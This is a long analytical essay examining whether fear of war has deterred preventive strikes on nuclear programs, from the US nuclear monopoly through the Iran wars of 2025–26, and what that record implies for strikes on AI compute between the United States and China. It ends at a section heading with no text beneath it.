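No state has bombed a great power to stop it from building AGI, so the closest evidence on whether the prospect of war deters preventive strikes comes from nuclear programs. Some governments have bombed a rival's nuclear program, while others planned an attack but didn't carry it out. The prospect of war is only one possible reason they held back.

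### The statistical record

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It found that fear of the other country mattered much more than the cost of attacking it. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two countries had fought before, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and worries about international condemnation made no apparent difference. In the condition d × L > C, governments with a large enough L were willing to accept a large C.

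Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of earlier violent conflict at 2.845 on their model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the original code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the result holds under different assumptions.

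States rarely attack nuclear programs outside wars. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites in countries without the bomb, but only a handful outside a war already under way. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but neither carried out its plan. Doreen Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* extends the record of preventive attacks to 2023 and finds that they have become more common.

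The finding about retaliation is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the attackers were already at war with their target and had little more to lose by bombing a reactor. The study also groups serious plans with actual attacks, so a government that prepared a strike and abandoned it for fear of the consequences still counts as willing to attack. The results would be the same even if that fear stopped many leaders at the last moment.

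The data also leave out programs that never began. If Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of preventive war deters some states from starting a program, most of the programs we can observe may belong to states that expected to hide them or expected their rivals to hold back. Restraint would then look more common than it would be if states started programs at random.

Costs play a larger role in Fuhrmann's own survey than in the statistics. The survey attributes American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the military costs, and Indian restraint toward Pakistan partly to fear of international condemnation. To see how much these costs mattered, we have to look at what leaders knew and decided in particular cases.

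### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

Between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, the United States had its best opportunity to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project that built the first bombs, argued in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make nuclear weapons. President Harry Truman never came close to ordering such an attack, and the military's war plans were for responding to Soviet aggression.

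US intelligence knew too little about where the Soviet nuclear facilities were for a limited strike to be a realistic option, so stopping the program would have meant defeating the Soviet Union. In May 1949, a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

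This fits Mearsheimer's theory well, since the United States had a devastating weapon but no route to a quick victory. NSC 68, the policy paper that shaped much of American Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war in April 1950 partly for this reason. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. But the paper came eight months after the first Soviet test, so it is better evidence about 1950 than about the years when only the United States had the bomb. Truman apparently never considered a strike seriously enough in those years for the expected costs of war to be what stopped him.

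### The United States and China, 1963–64

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace how seriously two American administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program. In January 1963, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told the director of the CIA that President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities.

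American officials studied air strikes on China's nuclear program, sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, a naval blockade and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. All the options had serious problems. An air strike plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed in December 1963 needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. When Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men.

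The chiefs had warned in April that unilateral action carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. They thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in. Kennedy therefore had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that July. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear China would become more restrained.

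Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful analysis of a strike on China's nuclear facilities. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), he estimated that a successful attack would put the facilities out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under less favorable circumstances. A more lasting effect would require destroying research laboratories and probably killing scientists and engineers, but aerial photographs could not show where the laboratories were.

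According to Burr and Richelson, the planner also feared Chinese retaliation against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and heavy damage to America's reputation. But he thought that if the United States bombed the facilities in response to Chinese aggression, China would most probably stop its aggression and respond with a political campaign.

He advised against a strike mainly because he thought the United States could live with a nuclear China. He expected China to remain far weaker and to be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, because it could not survive the response. His first conclusion was that the threat did not justify "great political costs or high military risks". In the condition for striking, L was too small to justify even a moderate C, and d was also small because a strike would have delayed China's program by only a few years.

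He was right to doubt that the United States had found all the important targets. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou and that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished. But Baotou had no such reactor, and Lanzhou had produced weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. Even a successful sabotage raid on Baotou would have left the plant supplying the bomb intact.

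On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China test a bomb rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if war broke out with China, and proposed asking the Soviet Union again about joint action. Johnson approved the recommendations the same day. The Soviet ambassador was not interested, and China tested its first bomb on October 16.

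Burr and Richelson emphasize that Johnson was determined to avoid a war with China. The presidential election was also seven weeks away, and he was running as the candidate of peace. Fear of war clearly influenced his decision, but his own State Department had already argued that a Chinese bomb was tolerable and that a strike would delay the program by only a few years.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

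Five years later, the Soviet Union threatened the same program, which by then had produced a small number of nuclear weapons. The crisis began on March 2, 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island, in a river between the two countries. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes how the fighting escalated and the Soviet Union began to hint at a nuclear attack.

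In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On August 18, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Later that month, US intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of a coming attack.

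State Department analysts still thought a Soviet attack unlikely, because the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and China could rebuild. They also saw a substantial risk of a "protracted, possibly all-out war". Gerson argues that China had little confidence in its nuclear force and relied mainly on the threat of a long conventional war, in which its huge population would be an advantage. If that threat worked, this is the clearest case in which the prospect of a long war deterred a preventive strike.

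We do not know whether the prospect of a long war deterred the Soviet Union. The reasoning about such a war comes from American analysts, and the Soviet records available to historians are incomplete. Soviet leaders may never have intended to attack. Gerson interprets their threats as an attempt to force China to negotiate over the border. China dismissed the threats in March but took them seriously after the director of the CIA told the press on August 27 that the Soviet Union had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. It agreed to talks a few weeks later. Once the threats had brought China to negotiate, the Soviet Union had less reason to attack, however damaging a war would have been.

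The threats were dangerous even though no strike followed. Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October, Mao Zedong and other leaders had left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. If the Soviet Union had misread the alert as preparation for an attack, it could have had a much stronger reason to strike than it had in August.

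### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site with precision weapons. Defense Secretary William Perry was confident that the attack itself would succeed. Fuhrmann quotes him as later saying that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

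They feared a second Korean War, with North Korean artillery close enough to shell Seoul. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that Perry and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told President Bill Clinton in May that they expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops to be killed or wounded in the first ninety days, along with enormous losses among civilians and North Koreans. General Gary Luck, the US commander in South Korea, thought a full-scale war might kill a million people.

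These figures are for a war, which a strike might not have started. If the chance of war was only 20 percent, the expected number of American and South Korean military casualties was still about 108,000. The gain was uncertain too. The CIA thought North Korea had probably already separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and a raid on Yongbyon might not have destroyed it.

On June 16, Clinton and his advisers were discussing sanctions and reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had offered to freeze the program. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. It stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected an attack to delay China's nuclear program.

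Of the four cases, North Korea provides the best evidence that the expected harm of war restrains leaders, because Clinton saw detailed estimates of how terrible a war would be and tried other measures first. But he never had to choose between attacking and letting North Korea continue its nuclear program. Perry's statement suggests that at least some of Clinton's advisers might have accepted the risk of war if diplomacy had failed.

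### Why they held back

These cases cannot show how often the expected costs of war deter an attack. Suppose leaders hold back 90 percent of the time if those costs strongly deter them, and 60 percent of the time if they do not. If we picked four cases at random and all ended in restraint, the odds that costs strongly deter leaders would rise about fivefold. But historians study these four cases together because the leaders held back, so the number of cases is not evidence either way. Any evidence that costs deterred these leaders has to come from their reasons for holding back.

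Several other explanations for restraint also involve the expected costs of war. The Soviet refusal to help against China mattered largely because the Joint Chiefs expected Soviet help to reduce the risk of escalation. An ally's opposition can also raise the expected costs. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had opposed a strike on the North in 1994, and a war would have been harder to fight without his support. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. Fuhrmann reports that the United States did not respond positively, and no attack followed.

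Doubts about success lower the expected gain from an attack, so they would discourage one even if the rival could not retaliate. The missing targets in China and the Soviet Union raised such doubts. Leaders who accept a new nuclear power think they have less to lose by waiting. This acceptance seems to have been at least as important as cost in the 1964 decision not to attack China.

The balance of power between two states may affect restraint by changing the cost of war. In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a very powerful state faces a weak one that is growing stronger, and that approaching parity between two strong states is less dangerous than scholars have traditionally thought. One reason is that war against a weak state usually costs less. Its outcome is also more certain, which matters to risk-averse leaders.

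The earlier bargaining example, in which the rival keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting, shows how this could work. In that example, a declining state with an even chance of winning never attacked if war cost it 4 units or more. Against a weak rival, where war costs the state only 1 unit and it has a 90 percent chance of winning now, it attacks if it expects that chance to fall below about 88 percent next year.

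In an earlier version of the study, Schub tested the idea on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programs. Moving from a balanced pair of states, such as Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, such as the United States and Iraq, raised the chance of preventive conflict by about 21 percentage points from a baseline of 16 percent. The effect is large, but the chance of conflict remains well below 50 percent. The baseline is high given how few peacetime attacks on nuclear sites there have been, so Schub's measure presumably includes lesser uses of force.

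American restraint toward China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 may not be evidence against Schub, even though the United States was far stronger than either. Schub measures strength by military spending, which is a poor guide to how much harm a weak state can do to a nearby target. North Korea could devastate Seoul despite its poverty, and China could attack Taiwan. Deterrence seems to depend on the damage a state can do in response.

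Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as any of this. Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) argues that leaders usually form their views about nuclear proliferation before they take office, and that these views strongly affect whether they consider preventive force. Leaders who expect deterrence to work against a new nuclear power have little reason to attack it, while those who expect it to be reckless or impossible to deter are more willing to accept the consequences of an attack.

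Kennedy and Johnson are a useful comparison because they faced the same Chinese program within two years of each other, and the presidency changed hands through an assassination rather than an election. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Johnson was calmer and unwilling to attack without provocation. This supports Whitlark's argument, but other things had also changed. By September 1964 the Soviet Union had refused to help, and the State Department had produced studies that Kennedy probably never saw. Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to know whether Kennedy would have attacked.

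The four cases moderately support the claim that high expected costs restrain leaders who think they can live with a rival's success, but offer much less support for that claim when leaders consider such success intolerable. Truman and Johnson expected their own nuclear weapons to keep deterring the new nuclear power, and Clinton reached a deal before he had to decide whether to attack. Kennedy came closest to seeing the rival's success as intolerable, but he died eleven months before China's test. Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin, who feared that an Iraqi bomb would lead to another Holocaust, sent his air force to destroy the Osirak reactor in 1981.

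## Nuclear programs that were attacked, from Osirak to Iran

Before 2025, only two countries had lost a nuclear facility to an air strike outside a war with the attacker: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel carried out both raids and suffered very little as a result. The raids and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, made it look as though a country could attack a nuclear program without suffering much in return. The attackers have suffered far more from the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026, and international inspectors still do not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

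### Osirak, 1981

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the research reactor later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the deal the first step toward an Arab atomic bomb. Israel first tried sabotage. In 1979, its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging two reactor cores bound for Iraq.

Begin's ministers disagreed about the consequences of an air strike. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, about half of those who spoke in the cabinet's debates opposed it. They feared it would unite the Arab world, harm the peace with Egypt and bring an American and European embargo, and that Israel would lose its own reactor at Dimona. Israeli military intelligence expected the political damage to be minor. The ministers also had to consider an intelligence report, described in Time's *Attack*, that Iraq might be able to start making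 two or three small nuclear weapons within a year.

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes and returned safely. The officer who planned the raid later put its direct cost at about $10 million, according to iHLS's *Destroying the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*. Documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials had worried that Israel might start a wider war, but Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States delayed delivery of some fighter jets to Israel for a couple of months. Israel's peace with Egypt survived, and no embargo followed.

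Scholars still disagree about how much the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed the program by up to 15 years. Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid did not substantially delay it and may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

Reiter argues in part that the Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, the bomb material Iraq hoped to get from it. Iraqi scientists expected about 2 kilograms a year, while the CIA estimated 1, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and international inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods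 in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times unnoticed. France could have cut off the fuel if it had noticed.

This argument depends more on the inspections than on the reactor's design. If the reactor had run from 1982 to the end of 1990, it would have made 9 kilograms of plutonium by the CIA's estimate, enough for one sophisticated bomb, or 18 kilograms by the Iraqi scientists' estimate, enough for three. So if inspectors had missed the plutonium production, Iraq could have had the material for a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, though Reiter thinks it would still have lacked a working design.

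Reiter bases the rest of his case on Saddam's response. Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors kept confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

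Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that Israel's raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, however, cites a direct order from Saddam in December 1979 to build a weapon, and thinks it is probably an exaggeration to say that the program began only after the raid. On his account, the raid made an existing program much bigger.

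Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense Reiter considers the best argued, says that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that this proved too difficult. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council staff member, argues that even a temporary setback was enough, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's chances for good.

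Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli estimate. He also thinks Iraq was making real progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Both sides could be partly right. The raid was meant to prevent an Iraqi bomb, so a secret program on course to produce one in the mid-1990s was a poor result. But without the raid, and with lax inspections, Iraq might have built a bomb from Osirak's plutonium even sooner. Any delay the raid caused was useful mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then lost a war to a large coalition, which nobody in Begin's cabinet could have foreseen.

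### Syria's reactor and the Stuxnet worm

Israel's next target was a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush declined. Israeli leaders worried that a raid would start a war with Syria, so they said nothing after their aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007. Their silence let President Bashar al-Assad play down the attack without losing face. He denied that the building had been a reactor, had the ruins cleared away and did not retaliate. Israel admitted responsibility only in 2018.

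Of all these attacks, the raid on Syria gained the most for the least sacrifice. *Seeking the Bomb*, a book about how states pursue nuclear weapons, describes the Syrian program as ultimately thwarted. As far as anyone knows, Assad had not revived it when rebels overthrew him 17 years later. The raid only partly explains this, since Syria was in a civil war for most of that time. Syria was also an unusually easy target, because its program depended on a single reactor and a foreign supplier.

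The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's program with Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. By the time security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Some American officials thought the sabotage had delayed the program by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful because Natanz kept producing enriched uranium throughout. By 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

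The attackers hoped to stay hidden and avoid a war. They avoided a war, but Iran built up its own cyber forces. Over the next few years, hackers linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company.

The 2015 nuclear agreement held Iran back more than the worm had. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted strict inspections. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, well beyond what a power station needs.

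### Twelve days in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses and missile forces, and killed many of its senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on June 22. Its bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire began two days later.

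Israel had some reason to expect that it could withstand Iran's retaliation. Iran had fired missiles at it twice in 2024 and done limited damage, and Israel had since badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. Iran answered the American strikes with a single attack on a US base in Qatar, which it announced in advance and which killed nobody. The United States also used, by press estimates, 100 to 150 of its THAAD missile defense interceptors, a substantial part of its stock.

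Estimates of the delay varied widely. Trump said the attacks had obliterated Iran's main nuclear sites, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's preliminary estimate was a delay of only a few months. The director of the CIA said several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, probably closer to two. Among independent experts, the Institute for Science and International Security thought the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's centrifuge program. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

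These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Iran would need years to rebuild an industry that could supply many bombs, but it might need much less time, and a much smaller plant, to make one bomb from the uranium it already had.

The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and at 60 percent most of the work of reaching 90 percent, the usual weapons grade, is already done. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But in February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the uranium had survived, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Diplomats said much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, which seem to have escaped destruction.

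The attacks also ended inspections at the most important sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities over the next eight months but none of the bombed ones. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by February they could not tell how much Iran had or where it was. Shortly before the Israeli attack, Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it was working.

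### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after a third round of US-Iranian talks ended without a deal. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 other senior officials. Iran then attacked Israel, US bases and America's Gulf allies. Its targets included Amazon data centers in the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers had carried almost a fifth of the world's oil exports. The two sides agreed to ceasefires in April and June, but fighting resumed in July.

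| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 days | 280 days by December 4, and continuing |
| Iranian retaliation | Missiles and drones at Israel; one attack on a US base, announced in advance | Missiles and drones at Israel, US bases in eight countries and Gulf states; attacks on shipping |
| US military deaths | None | 21 by October |
| Financial cost | About $6 billion to Israel | More than $47 billion to the US military alone |
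| Oil prices | Rose, then fell back within two weeks | Still more than 30 percent higher after nine months |

By October 16, the war had cost the US military $47.1 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Iran war cost reaches $47.1 billion, CENTCOM estimate shows* (2026). Replacing munitions accounted for about $29 billion, and missile interceptors were among the weapons in greatest demand. The total excludes repairs to US bases, where Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed hundreds of structures. The Pentagon's inspector general reported ammunition shortages and major aircraft losses, according to Israel National News' *Pentagon reveals cost of war in Iran* (2026).

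The costs kept rising after the opening air campaign ended in April. EconoTimes' *U.S. Iran Campaign Estimate Hits $33.4 Billion as Munitions Stocks Tighten* (2026) reports that the inspector general's estimate was $33.4 billion by June 29. The October figure is almost $14 billion higher, or about $125 million a day. Some of the increase may come from more complete accounting, but it is still large for a period in which Trump relied mainly on a naval blockade.

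Other people have suffered much more. Estimates of the death toll range from about 9,000 to 15,000, with most of the deaths in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen. The closure of the strait caused the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history and raised the cost of living around the world. The war has also politically weakened the leaders who started it. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lost his majority in parliament.

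Nine months of war have not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which it had still not inspected (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). That month Iran also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). Without inspections, any outside estimate of how much further the second war has delayed the program would be very uncertain.

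### Did the first strike make the second necessary?

The strikes of June 2025 gave the attackers a new reason to worry. Before the strikes, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and could check that it was still there. Afterwards, Iran had fewer centrifuges but a stronger motive to build a bomb, and nobody was monitoring the uranium. In Bas and Coe's model of a program that outsiders can only partly observe, a long period without new information is a reason for alarm.

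A strike that hits its targets could still leave the attacker in more danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran has a 10 percent chance each year of trying to make a bomb in secret, and that inspectors would catch nine out of ten attempts in time. The yearly risk of a secret bomb is then 1 percent. Suppose a strike halves Iran's chance of succeeding but doubles the chance that it tries, and that without inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies catch only half of all attempts. The yearly risk rises to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. The attacker would have had to keep the inspectors in place to benefit from the damage.

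But this does not make the second war necessary. The two governments were still negotiating, and Grossi had attended two of the meetings in Geneva that month to advise on verification. An agreement might have restored inspections and dealt with the uranium. The American government also gave reasons for attacking that had little to do with uranium, including regime change and the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters. Netanyahu had lobbied Trump for a joint attack aimed specifically at Iran's leaders.

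The timing also suggests that the uranium was only part of the reason. If the earlier strikes had set the program back nearly two years, as the Pentagon estimated, only about a third of that time had passed when the attackers went to war again. Either they no longer believed the estimate, perhaps because it did not cover a small secret effort, or they wanted more than delay.

The first strike may also have encouraged the second by making C look low. In June 2025 Iran did not close the strait, killed no Americans and agreed to stop after twelve days, and leaders who treated that war as a guide to the next would have expected a similar response. But Iran had good reason to hold back in 2025, when a limited response could help end the fighting. In 2026 its enemies had killed its supreme leader and were calling for the end of its government, so it had much less to gain from restraint. The harm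 a country does in retaliation can therefore vary greatly with what the attacker is trying to achieve.

### From a raid to a war of attrition

The fighting with Iran partly fits Mearsheimer's claim that limited attacks turn into wars of attrition. The attack of June 2025 was limited and ended quickly, but it left Iran able to rebuild, and the United States and Israel attacked again within nine months. The second attack was more ambitious from the start. They killed Iran's leaders on the first day, apparently hoping for something closer to a quick and complete victory, but the Iranian state survived and a long war followed.

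Since then, each side has been waiting for the other to give in. On December 4, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said he no longer needed a deal, because the blockade was choking Iran's economy. The blockade had turned back 163 ships by then, but Iran was still getting some oil past it. In September, some of Trump's advisers thought the war could last until the end of his presidency in January 2029, according to Babel's *Reuters*.

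The war might also end sooner. On December 6, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran could return to a truce and reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifted its blockade, according to Shorouk News' *إيران*. He said Iran had made the proposal through Qatar and Pakistan but had received no clear reply.

Much of the fighting is now about the strait, which was open when the war began. The attackers had no such problem to consider after Osirak or al-Kibar. A war can create new disputes that may take longer to settle than the original one would have.

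Domestic politics could prolong the conflict further. CBS News reports that Netanyahu's government was considering new strikes in late November, and that his opponents think renewed fighting could let him form an emergency government and put off leaving office. If they are right, he is like the governing faction in Powell's example, which prefers war because it would gain more from fighting than the country would. Trump said on December 4 that it would "make sense" for Israel to attack again once it had a new government.

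### Why the early raids were a poor guide

In a 2011 study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed the target or did not know where it was. The successful attacks came long before the country was close to having a bomb, when they were hardest to justify under international law.

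Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, applied these findings to Iran and considered an attack fairly unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries did so in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear program the following year, which fits the finding that states rarely strike a nuclear program without a history of violent conflict. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might be hiding others and had the expertise to rebuild. The attackers had more success against the known enrichment plants than this suggests, but much less against the uranium, which Iran could store in tunnels or move.

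*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive, as Syria apparently did. A state that has mastered the whole process of producing bomb material can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb after all. She warned in 2011 that this could happen in Iran. It has not clearly happened, since there is no public evidence that Iran has built a weapon in the 17 months since the first strikes.

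None of the three countries had nuclear weapons when its enemies attacked, and neither Iraq nor Syria was in a good position to retaliate. Attackers are more likely to choose targets they expect to strike without suffering much harm. The little harm they suffered from the raids on Iraq and Syria is therefore weak evidence about how much harm an attacker would suffer by striking a country that leaders had so far been afraid to attack.

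Syria is the only case where one attack seems to have been enough. Iraq rebuilt in secret until a much larger war stopped it, and Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken. After June 2025, the United States and Israel could have accepted the risk that Iran would recover or relied on a deal to limit that risk, but they went to war again. When an attacker has to strike repeatedly, the later attacks may cost far more than the first.

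The costs of the 2026 war were foreseeable. Reiter warned in 2005 that attacking Iran could disrupt the world oil market and lead to more terrorism, and in 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps mentioned the danger of a regional war. Those warnings may have helped restrain earlier American presidents, but they did not stop Trump and Netanyahu, who had attacked Iran eight months before the 2026 war and seen that the worst predictions did not come true.

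## Where AI programs differ from nuclear programs

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when their enemies bombed them. That alone makes a strike on AI compute much less likely than the nuclear record suggests. Some other differences increase the risk, mainly because AI can advance much faster than a bomb program. The table compares AI and nuclear programs for a possible strike between the United States and China.

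| Feature | Nuclear programs | AI programs | Effect on the chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how close the rival is | Sites can be hidden, but analysts know what to look for | Large sites are visible, but progress inside them mostly is not | Lower if leaders are calm, higher if they are frightened |
| Clear threshold | Bomb-grade material, then a test | None | Slightly lower |
| Copying and dispersal | A state can move uranium but not copy it | Developers can copy models and methods, but need large sites for training | Lower |
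| Civilian use and private ownership | Mostly state programs with few other users | Company programs with many other users | Lower for missiles, but agreements are harder |
| Speed | Years | Possibly months | Higher |
| Target's nuclear weapons | None in the countries bombed | Both countries have them | Much lower |

### What an attacker can see

Intelligence agencies have often misjudged nuclear programs. In 1964, American analysts were wrong about which site would produce the material for China's bomb. But they knew roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much compute a state needs for superintelligence, and a data center looks the same from above whether or not the engineers using it have just had a breakthrough. Sarah Kreps, in a volume with colleagues, considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than its arrival.

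In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the United States and China can track each other's progress. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can make up for a lack of hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too fast for a rival to understand it in time. China would have to watch at least a dozen American labs that work on leading models, some at several sites. And spying to measure a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its methods, so monitoring can itself cause a crisis.

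Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. The United States might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most labs is lax enough for a capable state to steal their secrets. They add that most projections have self-improving AI taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that China could probably track technical work in American labs, but thinks China would find the consequences much harder to predict. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence,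 so China might steal the relevant documents and still misjudge where the work is heading.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

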